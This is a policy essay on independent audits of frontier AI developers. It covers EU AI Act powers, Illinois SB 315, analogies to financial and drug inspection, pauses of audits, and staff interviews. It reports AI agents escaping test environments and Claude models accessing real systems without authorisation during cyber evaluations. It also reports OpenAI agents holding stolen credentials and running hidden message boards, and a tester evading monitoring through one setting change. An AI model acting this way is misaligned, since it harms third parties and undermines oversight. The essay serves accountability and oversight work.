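The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right if Borak's report appeared on the 26th. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another concerned copyright and training data.

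On 6 November, while the Commission was still analysing the developers' answers to the safety questions, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the new questions concerned incidents in which the companies' agents had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

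Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The regulator, like a private auditor, had trouble getting complete information. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The threat of a fine gives a developer a reason to disclose incidents, but only those it has detected. To find the others, an inspector would need to be able to access and search logs.

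Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Her November account mentioned no evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office has also called informal compliance dialogues its ["first tool of choice"](#), so the access power in Article 92, the broadest in any AI law, had apparently not yet been publicly tested.

In the same notice, the European Commission told developers that one important thing would not change in August. This caution may be partly due to limited staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people at the office work on AI safety, and they have to supervise every advanced model on the European market.

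### Auditors of online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The private auditors have a right to access all relevant data, enter the company's premises, and have their oral or written questions answered. The company must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

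The auditor has to identify in its report anything it could not examine and explain why. This makes a refusal harder to hide, even if the Commission never imposes a fine. But the auditor can't enforce its own rights, so it has to rely on the Commission to punish an uncooperative platform, and that platform may be paying the auditor again next year. Article 37 also gives the auditor no specific right to speak to employees in private, and it has no rule for what happens if a company halts an audit partway through.

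The audit checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Digital Services Act, such as those on illegal content and risks to users. An AI developer does not have to admit these auditors just because it trains a powerful model. The article is still a useful template for AI legislation. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit requirement as part of the same trend.

### Illinois SB 315

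In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

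Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor checks whether they did, and must also assess their internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The same part of the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence behind a developer's public safety claims.

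The auditor's right covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the Act requires developers to publish. The Act does not specify who decides what is necessary or whether "materials" includes the model. Its examples are documents, and it refers to copying and removing materials, which suggests that legislators mainly had records in mind. Records would probably be enough to check whether managers followed their policy, but an auditor who doubted the developer's test results would want to run some tests, which the Act might not clearly allow.

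Developers can impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring it to read documents on site or restricting note-taking. Restricting notes is understandable for a document that describes how to bypass a safeguard, but an auditor that had to reconstruct hundreds of decision records from memory would struggle to support its findings.

A developer faces a civil penalty if it "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit" as the Act requires, but there is no separate penalty for withholding evidence. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. The developer could reply that it hired a qualified auditor and received a signed report. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so an auditor would need some other way to press the developer for evidence.

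The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is also low. Every developer subject to the audit requirement has annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that wanted to keep something from an auditor could treat it as a modest expense.

The auditor's most effective response might be to describe the refusal in its report. The Act requires the report to describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but does not explicitly require it to list what the developer withheld. The developer then publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators seem to have anticipated that officials might obtain one, because the Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

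The Act has no provision on interviews or on what happens if a developer suspends an audit. Its whistleblower section protects safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not list the auditor. An employee who knew that managers had hidden a document would therefore have clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling the auditor.

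### Other American laws, bills and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, already in force, has similar requirements. Neither law gives private auditors a right to see a developer's evidence. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as generally following these two but unique in requiring an audit.

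Reporting duties may also not cover the incidents that most need investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois uses much the same definition. A developer in either state could have an incident serious enough to bring in outside investigators without having to report it to the state.

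Two California bills on AI audits did not become law in 2025. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that refused to provide evidence would mainly have risked losing its certificate. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. It did not give them a general right to evidence, and it included no procedure for compelling staff interviews or continuing a suspended audit.

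The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, cannot give auditors any rights unless it becomes law. DLA Piper also cites a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", from one legislator of each party, as a sign that federal lawmakers are considering independent audits. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets developers comply by following a designated federal regime whose audit requirements are at least as strict.

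The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not a law. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed it in September 2026, and Trump has called it "morally binding". According to Reuters, the accord is one page long and lists independent evaluation among four safety measures, but does not specify how to conduct it. If a developer cut off an auditor's access, the auditor could accuse it of breaking its word but could not use the accord to regain access.

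More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. These are sensible contract terms, but a developer can still decline to sign a contract that includes them.

### Company auditors and drug inspectors

Under section 499 of the UK Companies Act, a company's auditor may see its books and accounts "at all times". The auditor may also require any employee or officer to provide the information and explanations that the auditor thinks necessary. The auditor therefore decides what is needed, a question that Illinois leaves open. The same requirement can be made of people who have left the company, if they worked there during the period in question. Legally privileged information is exempt.

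Under section 500, a parent company must take all reasonable steps to obtain information from its subsidiaries abroad if the auditor asks for it. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from avoiding questions by keeping its records with an overseas affiliate.

Section 501 makes it a crime not to answer an auditor's questions without delay, unless answering was not reasonably practicable. The fine is at most £1,000, which is little for a large company, but the individual who failed to answer must pay it. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially false answer can go to prison for up to two years. Another section requires auditors to state in their report if they did not get everything they needed. Banks and investors read these reports and may react to such a statement much more strongly than a court would.

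A company cannot lawfully suspend these rights while the auditor remains in office. But financial auditing has settled standards, and most auditors know what a set of accounts should contain. An AI auditor with the same powers would often have to work out what to ask for.

American drug law has a more severe penalty for obstructing inspectors. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter a drug factory at reasonable times without suspecting a violation and, for prescription drugs, examine most of its records. Since 2012, the law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling the drug across state lines is then illegal, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

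The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that the company was hiding a defect, which would be difficult without the inspection. The rule also covers partial obstruction, which can include admitting inspectors and then leaving them in a conference room for most of the day. The FDA's guidance accepts delays with a reasonable explanation.

An equivalent rule for AI would bar a developer from selling a model if it obstructed an inspection. This would probably worry a large developer more than any fine in the Illinois law. But a ban on sales would not stop a company from using a model internally, and some of the risks that auditors investigate come from that use. To cover these models, a law would also have to restrict training or internal use. Legislators would need to define obstruction carefully too, because an engineer's honest refusal to hand over an unsafe file should not take a product off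 the market.

### Objections to compulsory access

Security is probably the most serious objection. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can test safety filters may learn how to defeat them, and that even the probabilities behind a model's outputs can reveal details of its size and design. A law requiring every large developer to admit auditors would increase the number of people who could do such damage.

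Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think precautions from other industries, such as escorts for visitors, could reduce the risk. The European Commission has to consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and Illinois lets developers impose their own security rules. A developer could use such rules to obstruct the audit. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators included having company employees watch them work and barring them from working at another developer at the same time. Observers could discourage staff from speaking, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of experts. A law could allow strict security while preventing measures that make the audit much less useful.

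Companies also object that audits take time and money. The highest cost that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit is about 0.12% of revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold. Developers may find it harder to spare the time of their security and research staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to manage the evaluation and following common protocols, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every detail. Cost therefore seems a poor reason to exempt the largest developers, though it is a good reason to exempt small ones, as Illinois does.

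A more difficult objection is that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. The audit requirement was still contentious among some industry groups after the Illinois legislature passed it, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Goyal and colleagues say that standards for an effective AI audit are not clearly defined. If lawmakers chose a method now, auditors might have to keep using it after better ones appeared, and companies might be encouraged to buy the cheapest report that satisfied the law.

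New York City's law on hiring software shows how little an audit requirement can achieve. Employers that use certain automated tools must publish bias audits, but researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had posted one. The law gave employers considerable discretion to decide whether it applied to them, so a missing audit did not prove a violation.

A law can guarantee access without prescribing tests. The UK Companies Act entitles auditors to the information they consider necessary and leaves most questions of method to the profession. The EU's implementing rules similarly list kinds of access that the Commission may choose from in each case. This flexibility is helpful because, as Goyal and colleagues found, the most useful resource depends on the question. Waiting for standards also carries a risk. Experts told Reuters that without standards and legislation, developers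 could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

Finally, compulsion might make developers less forthcoming. A company facing a statutory audit might provide only what its lawyers said it had to, whereas OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators much more than it had first offered. This is a real risk, particularly under a law as vague as the one in Illinois, but a willing company could still provide more than the law required.

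Voluntary access also makes auditors cautious. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting their report, though they stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

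## Can a developer pause or end an audit?

An auditor without a legal right to return needs the developer's consent throughout the audit. Embedded evaluators generally use the developer's laptops, building passes and passwords, all of which the developer can disable within minutes. Developers rarely need to do this, because they can limit an audit in less conspicuous ways.

| What the developer does | Effect on the evidence | What the public is likely to see |
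|---|---|---|
| Refuses to start | The auditor gets none | Nothing, unless somebody had announced the audit |
| Narrows the scope | Good evidence on fewer questions | The final scope, but perhaps not the one the auditor proposed |
| Delays | The findings may arrive after the decision they should have informed | A late report |
| Suspends the work | A gap, which the auditor may not be able to fill later | Often nothing |
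| Terminates it | An unfinished investigation | Perhaps a missing report, if anyone was expecting one |
| Declines to renew | One finished audit and no check on what happens next | Nothing, because the contract simply runs out |

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can usually do all six, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which it has done. OpenAI has "preliminarily agreed" to a second METR assessment of its monitoring, provided the two can settle on a scope. If the assessment never takes place, outsiders won't know whether OpenAI refused, METR turned down a scope that was too narrow, or the two are still talking. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope during the week he left. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having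 these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

Declining to renew is the easiest of the six because it requires no action from the developer. The Hugging Face investigation would have ended on 31 July if OpenAI had not invited the investigators back.

### What the published agreements provide

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms, for a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board.

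Transluce's list of terms doesn't cover pausing the pilot or ending it early. The dispute procedure covers access and "other conditions", so Transluce could presumably use it to contest a pause. But if a committee took three weeks to answer, half of the pilot would be over. OpenAI also supplies the devices and pays for the computing power. If it withdrew both, Transluce might lose its own notes along with its access to OpenAI's records.

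Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. If OpenAI ended the four-month pilot after two months, Apollo could presumably say so. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Those are reasons to refuse a particular item, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could also use them to end the whole pilot.

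No terms for ending METR's employee-like access at Anthropic appear to be public. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access, and an early end would surely count as one. Anthropic's earlier arrangements protected reviewers much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

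A developer with a veto can let the auditor finish, read the conclusions, and then keep the audit from becoming public. Readers know about Anthropic's veto only because Anthropic didn't use it. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, lists only a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information, and METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had used that right.

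### The silent exit in METR's four-company pilot

Developers could leave the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* without using a veto. METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole, as it stood between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and did not tie the work to any model's release. METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically.

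Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, but they had no right to veto the public report that METR wrote. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them.

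A company could leave the pilot for any reason, with no public record that it had taken part, until it approved the disclosure of any of its confidential information. METR prepared the private reports before these approvals, so a company could apparently read METR's view of it before deciding whether to stay. This is worse for the reader than a right to leave only in the first week, when the company would have had to guess what METR might find.

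METR said that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that this influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit. It was asking four competitors to reveal information about unreleased models through a process with no established template. A company might well have refused to join if leaving would attract press coverage. METR also acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

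Because a company could leave without explanation, nobody outside can know whether a fifth company took part and left. The report names four participants, and it would presumably look the same if there had been another. The exit option may also have affected how METR treated the companies that stayed, even if none threatened to leave, because METR had reason to avoid giving them cause to do so. METR says that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes these choices to its relationships with the companies, not specifically to the exit option, and it stands by its conclusions.

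A silent exit is also unfair to the companies that cooperate. The public can read about weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring because Anthropic let David Rein, a METR employee, try to get around it. An Anthropic employee initiated this exercise separately from the pilot. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rein found that changing one setting made an agent's activity much less likely to attract monitoring, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within a day. 80,000 Hours warned against concluding that Anthropic was uniquely vulnerable, since it was only the first company to invite such a test. A company with worse flaws could look better than Anthropic by silently leaving a similar exercise.

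METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, which 80,000 Hours described as open to any willing company. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. There is less reason to allow silent exits in a second round, because companies now have a published example of what they are agreeing to.

### What a hidden departure conceals

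Suppose 400 developers begin an audit, and 100 of them (25%) have a serious safety problem. If 60% of those 100 leave the audit and 10% of the other 300 do, then 60 developers with a serious problem leave, along with 30 without one.

Of the 310 developers that stay, 40 (about 13%) have a serious problem, compared with 60 of the 90 that leave (about 67%). Even if every auditor did perfect work, a reader who saw only the completed audits would think serious problems were about half as common in the industry as they are. With a list of departures as well, the reader would know which developers to look into.

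If the departures are secret, readers can't tell the 90 developers that left from those that never took part. Suppose another 300 never took part, and 25% of them have a serious problem, which is the usual rate. Readers then see 390 absent developers, of which 135, or about 35%, have a serious problem. Absence is therefore a weaker warning than a known departure would be, since 60 of the 90 that left, or about 67%, have a serious problem.

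A departure is evidence of a serious problem only to the extent that developers with such problems leave more often than others. In the example they are six times as likely to leave, so a departure multiplies the odds of a serious problem by six, from 1:3 to 2:1. If 40% of the developers without serious problems also left, perhaps because the auditor had poor security, the problem rate among those leaving would be only 33%. The reason for a departure therefore matters too. A public list of departures that omitted the reasons would be unfair to a developer that left because the auditor had lost its data.

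Publishing departures would also lead some developers with serious problems to stay in the audit to avoid the publicity, which is the intended effect. Others would refuse to start, and the auditor would learn nothing about them. METR's decision may have been right if the realistic alternative was a pilot with one or two participants. But an auditor can also make refusals visible by publishing the names of all the companies it invited.

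### Good and bad reasons for a pause

A developer should sometimes stop an audit, most clearly when there is a live danger, such as an agent escaping onto the internet during a test. Nobody should have to discuss contract terms before shutting that test down. But the danger justifies stopping only that test and others like it. The auditor can usually continue to read old incident reports or interview staff.

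A security breach at the auditor is another good reason to limit or pause an audit. METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that March, which gave METR access to public models. A developer that noticed the theft would have been right to cancel the key immediately, and perhaps to stop sending METR sensitive files until it understood what had happened. It would have had less reason to stop a METR employee from reading documents on the developer's own computers.

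An emergency can also make an audit temporarily impractical, because the engineers the auditor needs to interview are busy containing the damage. This reason for delay should not last long. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, and the outside investigators began work at OpenAI's premises nine days later.

An embarrassing finding is not a good reason for a developer to pause an audit, and neither is an employee speaking too frankly. An audit is most useful before a product launch, when its findings can still change the decision, so an upcoming launch is also a poor reason to pause, even though staff are busy and a mistake could be expensive. A lawsuit may justify withholding some legal advice from the auditor, but not stopping work on the logs.

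Developers will rarely admit to pausing an audit for a bad reason, and they can cite "security" to justify almost any pause. One way to test the explanation is to check whether the pause stops more of the audit than the danger requires. Another is to check whether the developer has stopped doing the paused work itself. If a test is too dangerous for an outsider to run, it may well be too dangerous for the developer's staff.

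### Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations

Anthropic's suspension of outside testing in the summer of 2026 mostly passes both tests. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full ability. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left the connection open.

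Anthropic had been in touch with two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. More tests could therefore have harmed other third parties who would not have known to complain. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations with internet access while it reviewed its testing infrastructure.

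A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the halt somewhat differently. It reported that Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and "briefly" paused internal ones, whereas the earlier account described a pause on tests with a possible route to the internet. Perhaps Anthropic widened the pause after 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Or the two descriptions may be loose summaries of the same decision.

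Before resuming its internal tests, Anthropic introduced a system that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests into more secure environments. It asked every organisation testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation.
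- Before a run, the evaluator should have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and should confirm that the task is solvable. An agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- The instructions should state which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and stop the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

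External evaluations had resumed by 31 August. The conditions address what went wrong, and Anthropic says it follows them in its own tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had also paused some training. According to Anthropic's post, the pause lasted several weeks for its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, some of which were still out of use at the end of August. A company looking for an excuse to exclude outsiders would be unlikely to interrupt training that mattered to its business.

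The pause still limited independent testing. The internal pause was brief, so for a period Anthropic could apparently test the hacking abilities of its unreleased models while outside evaluators could not. The three incidents had happened in an outside organisation's environment, which was a reason for the difference. But if Anthropic had decided during that period whether to release a model, it would have had to rely on its own tests.

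Anthropic's post also omits when the pause began and ended, which evaluators it affected, and any tests they had to abandon. None of these details would have helped an attacker. The new conditions may also restrict what evaluators can do. If an evaluator wants to test a pre-release model with internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. That is reasonable after what happened, but evaluators returned on terms that the developer wrote during the pause.

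### Auditors who leave, and inspectors who walk out

A British company can dismiss its financial auditor only if shareholders vote for the removal, and the auditor can send them a written response before the vote. In most cases an auditor who leaves early must give the company a statement of the reasons. If the statement contains anything that shareholders or creditors ought to know, the company has to circulate it, unless a court finds that the auditor is using it to seek "needless publicity for defamatory matter". A copy goes on the public register of companies. Shareholders can also go to court if the company removed an auditor because of a disagreement over accounting treatment or audit procedures.

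A company listed in the United States must announce its auditor's departure within four business days. It must say whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor from roughly the previous two years. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the company's account of the departure is correct, and publish the reply. American standards require the new auditor to question the old one before taking the job, which makes it harder to replace a difficult auditor with a more agreeable one. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI developers could replace auditors for the same reason, and recommend standardised terms of engagement to prevent it.

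These rules are useful because they make both sides explain why the auditor left. If an AI audit ended early, the developer might cite security while the auditor cited a finding the developer didn't like. Readers could not be sure who was right, but they would know the two disagreed.

The United Nations Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture can put pressure on a government that obstructs one of its visits by suspending the visit and announcing that it has done so. Its members inspect prisons, police stations and other places of detention in countries that have joined the relevant treaty. The subcommittee suspended a visit to Ukraine in May 2016 after officials denied it access to several places where it suspected the security service was secretly holding people. Ukraine then agreed to cooperate, and the subcommittee finished the visit that September.

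Announcing that a visit has been suspended lets the public know the inspection failed, but it does not always get the inspectors access. The subcommittee suspended visits to Rwanda in 2017 and Australia in 2022, and terminated both some months later. In Australia, the state of New South Wales had refused to let it into any detention facility.

The treaty also allows a government to object to a visit to a particular place only on "urgent and compelling grounds" of national defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder, and only if these temporarily prevent the visit. A declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. An AI agreement could similarly list a few grounds, each of which would justify a temporary pause in a particular part of the audit.

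An AI auditor could also walk out, if its contract let it explain why. The threat would be strongest against a developer that had already advertised the audit. But the subcommittee exists under a treaty and does not need the government's goodwill to continue, whereas an AI auditor that walked out of one company might stop getting invitations from others.

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows what an inspector can lose during an interruption. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and ended other monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. As a temporary compromise, Iran and the agency agreed that the agency's cameras would keep recording but Iran would hold the recordings. If Iran and its negotiating partners settled their differences, the agency could watch the recordings and reconstruct what it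 had missed.

They did not settle their differences, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost, and could not restore, "continuity of knowledge" about the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge they were shown, they would not know how many others Iran had made and moved elsewhere.

Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. It could plausibly argue that the damaged sites were unsafe to visit, but the suspension went well beyond those sites. Months later, the agency still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The stakes in an AI audit are different, but a suspension can also leave a permanent gap in the evidence. If a developer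 deletes its agents' logs after two weeks and suspends an audit for a month, the logs from about the first two weeks of the suspension will be gone when the auditor returns.

### What a suspension clause could contain

Preserving the evidence is therefore probably the most important part of any suspension clause. On the day of the pause, the developer would stop routine deletion of the relevant logs, messages and model versions. It could also give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When the audit resumed, the auditor could recompute the hash to check that the records were the same. The hash would reveal nothing confidential, but it also wouldn't show whether the developer had left out records before computing it, so the auditor would still need the completeness checks that METR used. The clause should also cover the auditor's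 own notes, particularly if they are on the developer's computers.

Giving written reasons for a pause takes the developer almost no effort. The developer should state its grounds, the part of the audit affected, and what has to happen before work resumes. A manager who has to sign a specific explanation may reconsider a weak one. If the explanation later turns out to be false, the auditor can quote it. But written reasons are of little use if the contract allows "security concerns" as an explanation, or if the auditor may not publish them.

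A time limit prevents a suspension from becoming an unannounced termination. For instance, the contract could allow ten working days, with one extension if the developer gives new reasons. After that, the auditor could treat the audit as over and publish what it had. The contract should also add the lost days to the end of the audit. Otherwise, a two-week pause would cut Transluce's pilot by a third. A real emergency might outlast any limit set in advance, but the developer could then explain this publicly.

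The developer's board should hear about a pause from the auditor as well as from management. Transluce can already contact the Safety and Security Committee directly and will also give it its complete findings. Such a committee can overrule a manager who is protecting a project, though it may be less willing to overrule the chief executive. Notifying a regulator would be more effective where the regulator has powers of its own. For example, if OpenAI or Anthropic suspended an audit, the European Commission could ask the company for the documents the auditor was about to see.

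The simplest remedy for the public is a register that lists each audit when it begins. Medical researchers already register clinical trials this way. On the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, a "suspended" trial may start again, a "terminated" one has stopped for good, and a "withdrawn" one ended before it enrolled anyone. Researchers are asked to give the reason. An AI register could record the same facts, along with who made the decision. If the explanation would expose an unrepaired weakness, the entry could give only a general category, with the details added later.

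A register would stop developers from leaving audits silently, so some would be reluctant to join. One compromise would be to let a developer withdraw quietly until the auditor receives its first confidential evidence, and to publish any withdrawal after that. Developers that already knew about their own problems could still leave early, but none could read the auditor's conclusions before deciding whether to leave quietly. METR's pilot apparently allowed developers to do that.

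An outside arbiter could decide whether the developer's reason for pausing or ending the audit was good enough. The arbiter would need to be quick, technically competent and trusted with secrets, which may rule out most courts. British construction law is a possible model. Either side in a dispute over a building contract can take it to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide, and both must comply with the decision even if they intend to challenge it later. Twenty-eight days would be too long for a six-week pilot, so an arbiter for AI audits might need to rule within a few days.

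A wrong decision would also be more dangerous, because a developer cannot recover a leaked secret the way a builder can recover money it was wrongly ordered to pay. The arbiter could instead order the developer to restore access to the parts of the audit that the danger does not affect, such as interviews and old records. If the developer still refused, the auditor could sue for breach of contract, but winning damages would not reveal what was in the logs. The contract should therefore let the arbiter publish a finding that the suspension was unjustified.

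## How much weight do staff interviews carry when managers are present?

A developer can weaken an auditor's staff interviews by sending a manager to sit in, without suspending the audit or restricting the auditor's access. The auditor then hears only what the employee is willing to say in front of someone who can affect their pay, and has to decide how much of it to believe.

### What staff can tell an auditor that records cannot

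In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the bolts that held it in place. Boeing told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents, that it could find no record of the removal. The investigators therefore had to rely heavily on interviewing factory staff.

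Interviews can reveal the reason for a decision, which even a complete record often leaves out. Suppose a release log shows that a manager approved a model after it had failed a safety test. The manager may have known the test was faulty or may have wanted to meet a launch date, and the log would look the same either way. Interviews can also reveal informal practice. If engineers usually fill in the release checklist a week after the release, every checklist will look complete, and only someone who has filled one in is likely to mention the delay.

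Interviews are perhaps most useful to auditors for showing them where to look next. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research asked to speak with the researchers looking into the incident at OpenAI, and spoke with nine of them in some depth. They asked how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and how the researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour. Several researchers mentioned that agents had been setting up message boards since at least May, which the auditors could not have learned from the July transcripts.

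Financial auditors often question staff, but under the American standard on audit evidence, the answers are not enough by themselves to support a conclusion about whether a control works. The international standard is much the same. One reason is that the person who runs a control has an interest in its reputation. Another is that even honest people tend to describe how a procedure is supposed to work. If an engineer says that somebody reviews every alert within an hour, the auditor should pick 30 alerts and check the times. The interview is still useful because it tells the auditor that there is a queue of alerts and provides a specific claim to test.

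### How an observer changes the answers

Staff may hold back in front of a manager because they fear reprisal. An employee who embarrasses a manager may lose a promotion, an interesting project or a job. Staff at AI developers often hold shares in the company, which can be worth more than their salaries. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity to be able to criticise the company.

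Survey research suggests that an observer's effect depends heavily on their relationship to the speaker. In a 2007 review of studies on sensitive questions, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan found that people admitted less when a parent was in the room, but that a spouse's presence had no clear effect. They thought the difference might depend on whether the bystander already knew the answer and whether the speaker feared the consequences of revealing it. If so, staff might speak fairly freely in front of a colleague from another team but hold back a lot in front of the manager who made the decision under examination.

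Asking the manager to leave reduces staff's fear of speaking openly but does not remove it. If only three people knew about an incident, the manager can probably guess who described it to the auditor.

It also does nothing about coaching before the interview. Some preparation is harmless or even helpful, since a witness who has reread their old messages will remember more. But a company lawyer may give staff the ordinary legal advice to answer only the question asked, and the auditor then misses whatever they would otherwise have volunteered. In the worst case, managers agree on a story and make sure everyone knows it. An auditor may notice that several people use the same unusual phrase, or that someone who can recite the policy can't describe the last time they applied it. A request to see a recent example on the employee's own screen is harder to rehearse for than a general question.

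Some observers are helpful. An engineer might tell the auditor that a safety filter was switched off in June, and a colleague might add that this happened only on a test system. Without the correction, the auditor could publish a serious mistake. A witness who may have broken a rule also has good reason to want a lawyer, but in the United States a company's lawyer represents the company, and lawyers routinely warn employees of this before questioning them. That lawyer may have to choose between protecting the employee and protecting the employer.

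The auditor can get most of this help without a manager in the room. It can interview the engineer alone, then raise the technical points with the engineer's colleagues in a separate meeting without naming anyone. If the colleagues disagree about the filter, the configuration log should show who is right.

### A worked example

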